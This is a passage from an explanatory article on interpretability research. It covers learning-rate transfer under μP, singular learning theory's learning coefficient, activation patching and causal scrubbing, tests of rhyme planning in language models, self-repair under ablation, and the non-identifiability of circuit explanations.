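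Jerpelea proposes a similar test for hidden variables as future work. A researcher would choose a variable that occurs naturally in text, perhaps a syntactic one, estimate how it changes from token to token in a training corpus, and use that estimate to predict its geometry in a language model such as OLMo.

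## Can a theory of training say which mechanisms will form?

Each derivation so far covers one task or one kind of data. Simon and colleagues want a general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the network's architecture, data, loss and weight-update rule, and derive measurable quantities, mostly coarse aggregates such as the loss on new data. They follow the example of physics, where the ideal gas law gives the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

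### Carrying a learning rate from small to large models

One success concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far each weight moves in a training step. Training is slow if the rate is too low, and the loss can diverge if it is too high. Finding a good value takes many trial runs, which are expensive for a large model, so developers would like to find the value on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In the usual set-up this fails, because the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider.

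A simplified calculation shows why. A neuron's input is a sum with one term for every neuron in the layer below. Suppose those neurons all have activations of about 1, and one training step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum. The sum then rises by 1 if the layer below has 1,000 neurons and by 10 if it has 10,000, so a step that suits the smaller network overshoots in the larger one. Dividing the larger network's learning rate by ten brings the change back to 1. The random starting weights need a different correction because their contributions have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of neurons.

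Theorists generalise this by writing each setting as a constant times a power of the width, such as η = η₀ × widthᶜ, and asking which exponents allow useful training as the width goes to infinity. According to Simon and colleagues, training under any workable choice either changes the network's output while barely changing its internal activations, or changes the activations substantially. The exponents for the second outcome make up the maximal update parameterization, or μP. In an experiment with transformers of several widths, the best learning rate fell with width under the standard set-up but stayed nearly constant under μP. Developers can therefore tune η₀ on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and keep it for a wide one.

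The exponents count as a prediction because they come from the equations of training and anyone can check them on a network that hasn't been trained yet. But the derivation assumes infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. Later studies suggest that a few summary statistics stabilize quickly as networks widen and largely determine the best settings.

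### What an aggregate leaves open

Theorists describe μP as the choice that allows "feature learning", but they mean less by this than interpretability researchers would. They disagree about the full definition and agree only that the activations for a given input must change during training. Their calculations don't cover what the activations come to represent. Infinite width simplifies the mathematics because theorists can treat a layer's neurons as a population and ignore what each one does. In simple tasks, they can still show that groups of neurons specialise in different parts of the input, but nobody has done this for the features of a language model.

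Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters, and they can extend that curve to predict the loss of a larger model. But they can't tell from the loss which mechanisms the model will learn. A Clock network and a Pizza network can both add perfectly, so someone who knew only their accuracy could not tell which algorithm either had learned. Researchers have to measure even the steepness of the curve, because no theory reliably derives it from the data and the architecture.

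Simon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and consider it natural that interpretability is still largely qualitative, because meaningful functions are hard to write down. Nobody can write a formula that uses pixel values to distinguish dogs from cats, which is why people train networks to do it. A mechanics of learning would be quantitative, but they expect it to be "too low-level" to settle questions of meaning on its own.

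They therefore propose an exchange between the two fields. Learning mechanics could state interpretability's working assumptions, such as linearity and sparsity, mathematically and show when they hold. It could also explain why particular mechanisms develop. Interpretability researchers would supply findings to explain, as they did with the waves in networks that add numbers. That is one of the few cases in which a theory of training has identified the parts of a mechanism, which was possible because the whole task fits in a short formula.

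### The learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability tries more directly to explain how mechanisms form. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability and treats training as a series of transitions from one kind of solution to another. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function.

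The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, some settings of the weights have a loss within a small amount ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of the set of all such settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of two weights, u and v, with loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with loss below ε form a strip. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the strip becomes 10 times narrower, so its area is proportional to the square root of ε and λ is 1/2. If the loss were u² + v², each weight would affect it separately, and the settings with loss below ε would form a disc. Making ε 100 times smaller would then make the area 100 times smaller, so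 λ would be 1.

In simple cases like these, each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't change the loss adds nothing. A network with d weights, all fixed by the data, would have λ = d/2, and redundant weights lower λ. Barez and colleagues describe λ as a measure of a network's effective complexity near its current weights, though strictly this is the *local* learning coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the local version is more practical because researchers rarely have access to the best solution overall.

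### When a more complex solution wins

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, which begins with a probability for every setting of the weights and revises all of them in the light of n training examples. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. For a setting with average loss L, the examples multiply the starting probability by e^(−nL). Around any solution, only settings within about 1/n of its loss keep much of their probability, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two factors gives the total probability near the solution, up to a constant. The negative logarithm of that product is the free energy:

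F ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the second term with message length. One could send someone the training data by first describing a network and then listing whatever it fails to predict. The description has a length of about λ log n, which is shorter for a solution with a small λ because its weights can be specified less precisely.

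Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. B predicts slightly better but is much more complex. Their free energies are equal when

0.01n = 45 log n, which gives n ≈ 48,600.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 | A |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 | B |

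The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. 1,000 examples after the crossing point, B is nearly 9,000 times as probable as A. The exact crossing point is less certain because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If those terms favoured A by 10, the crossing would come about 1,100 examples later.

If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the smaller λ, so *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as the quantity that determines the choice among equally accurate algorithms. This comes close to predicting a mechanism, but it requires a list of candidate algorithms and the λ of each. λ is a single number, and very different computations can have the same value. It is also hard to calculate, even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for cases that an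 earlier formula does not cover, and notes that the formula's results can be far from known values.

### Measuring λ during training

For most networks, researchers have to estimate λ. They draw random settings of the weights from the neighbourhood of the trained ones, in a way that favours settings with low loss, and calculate

estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network),

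where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. With one weight and a quadratic loss, the estimate comes out as 1/2 however steep the curve is. A steeper curve keeps the samples closer to the bottom, and the two effects cancel.

Researchers have repeated this measurement throughout the training of small transformers. According to Ji and colleagues' summary of these experiments, changes in the estimate mark stages of learning. In models whose mechanisms were already known, measuring another version of λ for each attention head distinguished heads with different roles.

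Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to increasingly coarse grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. If λ measures complexity, a model with a larger λ should need more bits per weight to stay below that limit. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98, although the fits left out some of the saved copies. This is useful evidence that the estimates capture something real, because rounding the weights involves no random sampling. But it concerns the complexity of whole models and doesn't show what any part of them computes.

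### Does λ follow a known circuit?

One objection to this work is that researchers often name the stages after seeing a bend in the curve. They look for something that changed at about that time, and can usually find a candidate because many things change during training. Ji and colleagues designed a stricter test in which they first identified a circuit without looking at λ.

They studied how a Pythia model with a billion parameters closes nested brackets with the correct type. The model is only moderately good at this, closing 59.5% of brackets correctly when there are four types. Using interventions, they assigned roles to 26 of its 144 heads and MLPs. Removing the directions that carry the list of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions changed it little. They then measured the loss around all 144 parts at 154 points in training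 and compared these measurements with the effect of ablating each part.

The simplest of their geometric measures is how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in a part's weights. From one saved copy to the next, changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablation. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared each part's measure with the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that all the parts share, which would be of little help in spotting a particular circuit as it forms.

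A second measure counts the directions that the data constrain, which makes it closer to λ, and it is more specific to each part. Changes in this count correlated at 0.47 with changes in the effect of ablation for parts outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for parts inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a part of the circuit can grow more influential along directions that are already constrained, so the count doesn't change. If they are right, someone tracking λ could miss much of a circuit's growth.

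The same experiments are also relevant to the complaint that estimates of λ are rough. Urdshals and colleagues had already named two main limitations of the estimates, that they depend on the sampling settings and that they probably differ from the true values. Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling procedure moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. They kept their own samples within a region where the predictions hardly change, but their results still come from one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, the ranking of the 144 parts by estimated λ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by ablation on bracket strings. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit.

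### Training is not Bayesian

A deeper objection is that nobody trains language models by Bayesian learning. Training follows a single path through the possible weights, and that path depends on the starting point and the learning rate. The free energy formula includes the number of examples but not the number of training steps. Grokking happens while the training set stays the same, so the formula could explain why the general solution is preferable, but not when the network will switch to it.

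λ can be useful even if the Bayesian account of training is wrong, because it describes the shape of the loss around a set of weights, and that shape is the same however the network got there. This justifies using λ as a measurement, but not the prediction that a network will move from A to B.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary training avoids narrow valleys in the loss, which would push it in a similar direction. If the loss has curvature s in some direction, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − ηs. When s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to it. For several training methods that use all the data at every step,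 researchers can model the whole path as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature.

But λ can be high even where curvature is low. In a bowl that slopes gently in every direction, every weight affects the loss, so λ takes its largest possible value, d/2. Simon and colleagues think developmental interpretability shares their goal but uses different tools, and they see room for the two groups to share methods. An obvious place to start would be deriving when ordinary training favours a small λ.

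### What does training select?

Any theory that training favours some circuits over others has to specify what counts as one circuit, which is difficult. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the components behind particular abilities appear after a similar number of training tokens in models of different sizes, so someone who has studied a small model can reasonably guess when a component will appear in a larger one. However, the attention heads that implement an ability may change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same, and the number of components in the circuit also fluctuates. Whether training has replaced the circuit or preserved it then depends on whether a circuit is defined as a particular set of heads or as the algorithm they implement.

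*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) examines this problem for "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits are units of selection in training, as organisms or genes are in evolution. CarolusRenniusVitellius began by assuming that the idea was sound and only needed a precise way to mark where one circuit ends and another begins, but concluded that these apparent details are the real source of confusion. The predictions of circuit Darwinism vary greatly with the exact definitions of a circuit and of the environment that selects it, and the obvious definitions do not seem consistent with one another.

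The account of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one shows that the evolutionary picture can produce good predictions. Here, unlike in most cases, researchers could say in advance how each circuit would behave on new inputs, and the two behaved differently. But nobody has a list of the competing circuits in a language model. CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests finding the parts of a network that training strengthens or removes together, and defining circuits as those groups. The essay presents this proposal as incomplete, and Simon and colleagues list formally defining features and circuits as an open problem for their own theory.

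## How do researchers design experiments that separate rival explanations?

Nobody can yet derive a language model's circuits from a theory of training, so researchers test explanations of trained models case by case. They can do this without an exact theory if they have at least two explanations that predict different results for the same measurement. They work out each prediction, preferably before running the experiment, then change something inside the network and see which result they get. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Clock from the Pizza this way. Much of the field has been less systematic. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, argues that most studies rely on ad hoc evaluations and that researchers often don't define their basic causal units.

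### A network that adds three numbers

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a network with three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, that adds three numbers perfectly. Suppose one researcher thinks L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, and another thinks it holds only the first. Both explanations predict the right total for every input, so testing the network on more sums can't separate them.

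Ablation doesn't help much either. If setting L3 to zero changes the answer, that shows the network depends on L3, which both researchers already expected. The size of the change is also hard to interpret, because an activation of zero doesn't necessarily represent the number zero.

Activation patching is more informative. The researchers run the network on [4, 5, 6], store L3's activation, and insert it while the network processes [1, 3, 5]. If L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should add 9 and 5 and output 14. If L3 holds only the first number, the network should add 4, 3 and 5 and output 12.

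To separate rival explanations, the inputs must give a different answer under each one. If L3 held the sum of the second and third numbers, the answer would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. Taking the activation from [2, 5, 9] avoids this overlap. Those numbers differ from the originals by 1, 2 and 4, so each possible combination of numbers in L3 gives a different total.

The result of one swap could match an explanation by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Each time, they make the same swap in the network and in the simple algorithm they think it follows. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the outputs always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network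 for the chosen matching between their parts. If the two inputs in every pair are identical, the swaps change nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The table shows how the adding network would score if the researcher proposed that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers. The other neurons supply whatever L3 does not. The percentages are calculated over every possible pair of inputs.

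| What L3 really holds | Answer with L3 from [4, 5, 6] | Answer with L3 from [2, 5, 9] | Accuracy, inputs 0 or 1 | Accuracy, inputs 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two | 14 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| First number only | 12 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Sum of the last two | 12 | 15 | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 16 | 50% | 10% |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 | 37.5% | 6.7% |

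A wrong explanation can score 50% when the inputs are only 0 or 1, and a neuron with no role scores 37.5%. A moderate score therefore means little until researchers calculate what the rival explanations would score on the same inputs.

Geiger and colleagues use another task in which neither original run produces the answer expected after patching. A network sees two pairs of shapes and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square should give "false", because only the first pair matches. A square and a pentagon followed by two triangles should also give "false", because only the second pair matches. If the network compares each pair separately, inserting its result for the two triangles into the first run should produce "true", while a patch that only carried over the final answer would produce "false".

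The researchers built one such network by hand, so they knew where each comparison took place. They couldn't tell this from the weights of a trained network, so they searched for a rotation of its activations that made the algorithm fit. A search with too much freedom can also make a wrong algorithm fit.

### What to put in a part's place

Researchers who ablate part of a network have to decide what to replace its activation with. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activation, and resampling ablation uses its activation on a randomly chosen other input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling because researchers usually want to know whether a part carries information that matters for the task, not whether the network could work without it.

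If a part's activation is always close to 10, it carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero could still ruin the output because later layers adjusted to that value during training. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but it can also give later layers a value they have never received. For example, if a part's activation is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average is zero. Resampling uses only activations that the part produces, so it removes only the activation's connection with the current input.

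Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, developed this idea into causal scrubbing, which tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher draws the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step. The diagram determines which activations should be interchangeable.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. One explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C doesn't matter. When the network processes (5, 6, 7), this explanation allows researchers to replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but not B's, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. They can replace C's activation with one from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and makes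 all the permitted replacements at random. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

Redwood Research tested an explanation of how a small transformer checks whether brackets balance. The explanation consisted of a general claim about which three attention heads matter and two more specific claims about how those heads get their information. Redwood measured performance on a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. Testing the general claim with the first specific claim preserved 88% of performance, and testing it with the second preserved 84%. When all three claims were tested together, a single run could combine activations from up to 51 inputs, and performance fell to 72%. The explanation was therefore roughly right but missed or misdescribed something.

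The same test showed that the usual account of induction heads was less complete than it seemed. In a two-layer model, the simplest version recovered only 35% of performance on text where such heads are likely to help. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and letting information flow along several other routes.

Part of that improvement was to be expected, because each route added to an explanation leaves the researchers less to replace at random, which makes the test easier. An explanation in which everything matters would score 100% without explaining anything. Scores are therefore most useful for comparing explanations that are about equally specific.

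Causal scrubbing can also miss errors in an explanation. Researchers can't use it to tell which of two properties a part of the model detects if the two always occur together in the data. It can also make an explanation look better than it is when the explanation leaves out parts that work against the behaviour, because scrambling those parts may improve performance.

One of the method's creators later wrote in a comment that its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability within months. He or she thought that few others had adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. But another commenter had used it to check the account of modular addition and found that the account held up quite well.

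### Does Claude plan its rhymes?

In the best-known experiment of this kind on a large model, researchers at Anthropic in 2025 asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "a starving rabbit". The model may have improvised, writing the line word by word and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end, or it may have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led there. Either process could produce the same poem, so the text alone doesn't show which one the model used.

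The researchers expected improvisation. They used a cross-layer transcoder to find features that contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token between the two lines. This suggested planning, but the words could have been associations that the model never used, so the researchers suppressed these features or added others. The table lists what each explanation implies for these interventions.

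| Change at the newline | If the model improvises | If the model plans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" | The words leading up to the rhyme stay much the same | The line leads up to a different rhyme | The wording changed to suit "habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", and add "green" | The model still picks a rhyme at the end | The line ends in "green" | "Green" became a likely ending, but only when the change was at the newline |
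| Add "rabbit" or "green" in other poems | The added word has little effect on the ending | The line ends in the added word | It did in 70% of cases, in a random sample of 25 poems |

The second result is especially useful because it tests a third explanation, that adding a strong enough "green" feature anywhere would make the model write "green". If so, the same change should also have worked at other tokens, including those closer to the end of the line.

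The comparison of positions comes from only one poem, and 25 poems is a small sample. Adding a word shows that the model can follow a plan placed at the newline, but not how often the model makes one itself. Suppressing features that were already active is better evidence of what the model normally does, but the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

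### Information that is present and information that is used

Later tests on open models gave mixed results. They illustrate several principles from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026). The paper draws on the history of neuroscience, where researchers had to learn what they could conclude from each kind of evidence. One principle is to distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses.

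Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for planning in 14 models from three families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from activations at the newline. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the new line. This result alone might have suggested that all three models plan.

The researchers then used activation patching. For example, they stored activations from a couplet whose first line ends in "fear" and inserted them while a model completed one whose first line ends in "fright". If the patch worked, the model would rhyme with "fear" instead, with an ending like "and hoped that someone would appear". When they patched the newline in every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time. The other 13 models switched at most 7% of the time, with the largest Qwen model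 at 1% and the largest Llama at 2%. In those two models, patching the last word of the first line worked about three-quarters of the time. Both were therefore still taking the rhyme from the earlier word, even though it was also present at the newline.

Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each. Control patches from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect did not come from simply disturbing the model.

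Ma and Rui's search for the parts responsible for the rhyme illustrates another of Hu and colleagues' principles, treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Replacing the output of any single attention head at the newline had no measurable effect. Replacing the three heads that attended most to the rhyming word did almost nothing, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. A researcher who assumed the right unit was a single head could have concluded that attention did not carry the rhyme. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui changed only the information that travelled from the last word through these five heads, which changed the rhyme 57% of the time. That is close to the 63% they got by replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer.

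An experiment can easily fail to separate the two explanations, as one in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) did. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin suppressed features for one rhyme and added a feature for "around" at each token in turn. At the last token in the prompt, the probability of "around" rose from about 1 in 20 million to 46%, and nothing similar happened at any other token. Jacopin presented this in the paper's first version as a replication of Anthropic's planning site, but reported in a July 2026 correction that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in the models tested.

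The prompt's last line was "And found a hidden passage", so only the rhyming word was missing. A model that improvises would select its rhyme at that point, so both explanations predict a strong effect there.

*What's the Plan?*, another 2026 paper, reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. Ma and Rui report that the place where this works in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters is the last word of the first line. That location also fits both explanations, because even a model that improvises has to use that word's sound to produce a rhyme.

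A better test looks for effects on words that come before the planned one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the choice between "a" and "an", which a model has to make before it writes the next word. In Qwen3 models that plan, a feature for "accountant" causes the model to write "an". The paper finds that this ability increases with scale, but even the larger models tested, with up to 14 billion parameters, seldom plan far ahead when writing couplets.

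### When other parts compensate

Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does, because the result also depends on how the rest of the network responds. In their example from zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover their singing. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, which makes the region look more essential to singing than it is.

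In language models, ablation often has the opposite problem: it underestimates a component's contribution because later components compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single attention heads. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Later components have then made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

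Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the rescaling between layers, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it larger than before.

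This is one reason the ablation method affects the result. For one head in Pythia-160M, the rescaling strengthened the remaining signals on 91% of the examined tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had also been raising it. Hu and colleagues make the same point about activation patching, where results can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which measure they use, and they treat the choice of measure as part of the evidence.

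Self-repair can also hide parts of a circuit. GPT-2 Small has a circuit for completing sentences with the right name, in which three heads copy the name to the output and eight documented backup heads can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads by the effect of ablating each one. The chance that a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head was 60%, not much better than a coin toss. When the paper instead ranked heads by how much their effects grew after the three main heads were removed, the chance rose to 94%.

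### Backup or counterweight?

These results left open what a compensating part does in an intact model. It might be a backup that switches on when another part fails, or a counterweight that always opposes the other part and has less to oppose once that part is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had found something like a counterweight in GPT-2 Small, where two heads that normally push against the predicted name accounted for 39% of the self-repair. But complete removal can't separate the two explanations in general, because both imply that the part will help more afterwards.

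Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a measurement for which the backup and counterweight explanations predict different results. If researchers weaken a signal gradually, a backup should stay at its normal level until enough of the signal has gone, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the loss from the start.

They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they called the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the core's activation by a controlled dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. If the counterweight explanation is right, another part's contribution to the correct verdict should follow a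 straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core gives no signal, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the core. For a counterweight, γ is negative.

A made-up example shows why different ablations give different amounts of self-repair. Suppose the core's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. A counterweight's own contribution is 1, and its γ is −3.

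| Change to the core | Activation | λ | Counterweight's contribution | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, if the mean is 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation from the false partner | 2 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | 7, if the line continued | 9 |

The counterweight is the same in every row, but the measured amount of repair depends on the kind of ablation used. Zero ablation pushes the core past its value for a false statement, so it isn't neutral here. In the real models, the response levelled off somewhere beyond λ = −1, so the straight line applies only between −1 and 1.

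Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new results with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably, 52 by counteracting the core and 16 by acting in the same direction. These results are good evidence against backups that switch on suddenly, though another smooth curve might fit as well as a straight line.

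They also compared γ with the weights. The more closely a part's input weights matched what the core writes to the residual stream, the stronger its response tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Researchers can therefore use the weights to make a modest prediction about an intervention. They can estimate which parts will respond most, but not whether those parts will reinforce or counteract the core.

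### How the parts depend on one another

Even if researchers know the role of each part, they may not know how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse moves, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, both might hold the same information as a safeguard, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. These results suggest that either half can keep the information and restore it in the other.

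Ahmad and colleagues ran a similar test on the three models that had two core neurons. If the two neurons acted independently, the effect of changing both should equal the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. At small doses, the combined effect was larger than that sum. The researchers attribute this to the unchanged neuron still carrying some of the signal when they changed only one. Testing each neuron alone would not have revealed this overlap.

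### Where the rivals come from

A well-designed experiment can separate the explanations researchers thought of, but it doesn't supply the ones they missed. In the poem experiment, for example, the model might choose a shortlist of rhymes at the newline and settle on one partway through the line. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, and suppressing one led the model to use the other, which a shortlist would also explain. To test this, researchers could replace the planned word at successive points in the line and see when the replacement no longer changes what the model writes.

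There are too many possible explanations to test them all. Even for a fixed algorithm, Stanford AI Lab describes the number of ways to match its steps with parts of a network as astronomically large. Researchers use probes and similar tools to narrow the list, but these tools can favour information that is present in the network over information that the network uses. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 parts for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsehood, so, as they point out, the ratio of counterweights to other parts may be specific to that selection.

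Formal criteria make explicit the standard a circuit should meet, but someone still has to propose the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three requirements into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

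Researchers also need judgement when a prediction fails. Sharkey and colleagues explain that either the description of the parts is wrong or the researchers divided the network into the wrong parts, and the failed test may not show which. Geiger and colleagues treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, but their framework has no rule for choosing which alternative to try next. Anthropic's researchers were looking for signs of improvisation when they found the rhyming words at the newline, and did not derive the planning explanation from a theory.

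## Why can several explanations pass the same tests?

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every explanation of a given kind and count how many pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this and nearly always found more than one that passed. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Because several explanations meet the criteria equally well, more data of the same kind would not help researchers choose between them.

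### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (the OR gate) and that the inputs are not both 1 (the NAND gate). Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes. To explain the network fully, one has to identify which gates it uses and which neurons compute them.

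Méloux and colleagues first searched the network for circuits by deleting neurons and connections in every possible combination and running what was left as a network of its own. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the neuron's activations matched the gate's output. A circuit had 536 consistent assignments on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

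They also started from the algorithm. They took the two ways of building XOR described above, matched the gates to groups of neurons, and tested each match with interchange interventions. In total, 159 matches passed every test. These included matches for both algorithms, and each algorithm fitted several parts of the network.

The paper lists some of the explanations for another XOR network, which show where such numbers come from. One circuit in that network has 24 consistent readings. A neuron in its first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. If activations above −0.003 count as 1, the neuron is a NAND gate. If only activations above 0.321 count as 1, it is a NOR gate, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. A second neuron follows the same pattern, so in twelve readings the first is NAND and the second is NOR,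 and in the other twelve they swap roles. In some readings, a later neuron computes the OR of these two, and in others it copies the NAND neuron. These two descriptions would differ only if the NAND neuron were 0 while the NOR neuron was 1, which no input can produce.

The totals therefore exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. The choice between NAND and NOR arises only because the explanations had to treat every neuron as a yes-or-no gate, although this one has three levels of activation. Researchers could also test the later neuron by forcing the combination that never occurs naturally. But interventions left some ambiguity. In the same network, four of the 56 possible formulas for XOR passed every interchange test. These four are two formulas, each with a second version that relabels 0 and 1, and one of the two only adds a redundant check to the other. The tests did not show which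 of two neurons computes the OR.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from the algorithm. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

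Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Language models learn many tasks at once, so they may have less of this ambiguity than their size suggests. The researchers could not search a large network exhaustively, but they searched the last few layers of a larger one that tells handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone.

More than one of these explanations may be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of the problem. In underspecification, many explanations fit the available data, and researchers can reduce their number by allowing only some kinds of explanation. In overdetermination, the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Two different circuits can then both pass because both exist, so it is a mistake to call either one "the" circuit.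 Researchers need more targeted interventions to find out how each mechanism contributes to the behaviour.

### When the map does the work

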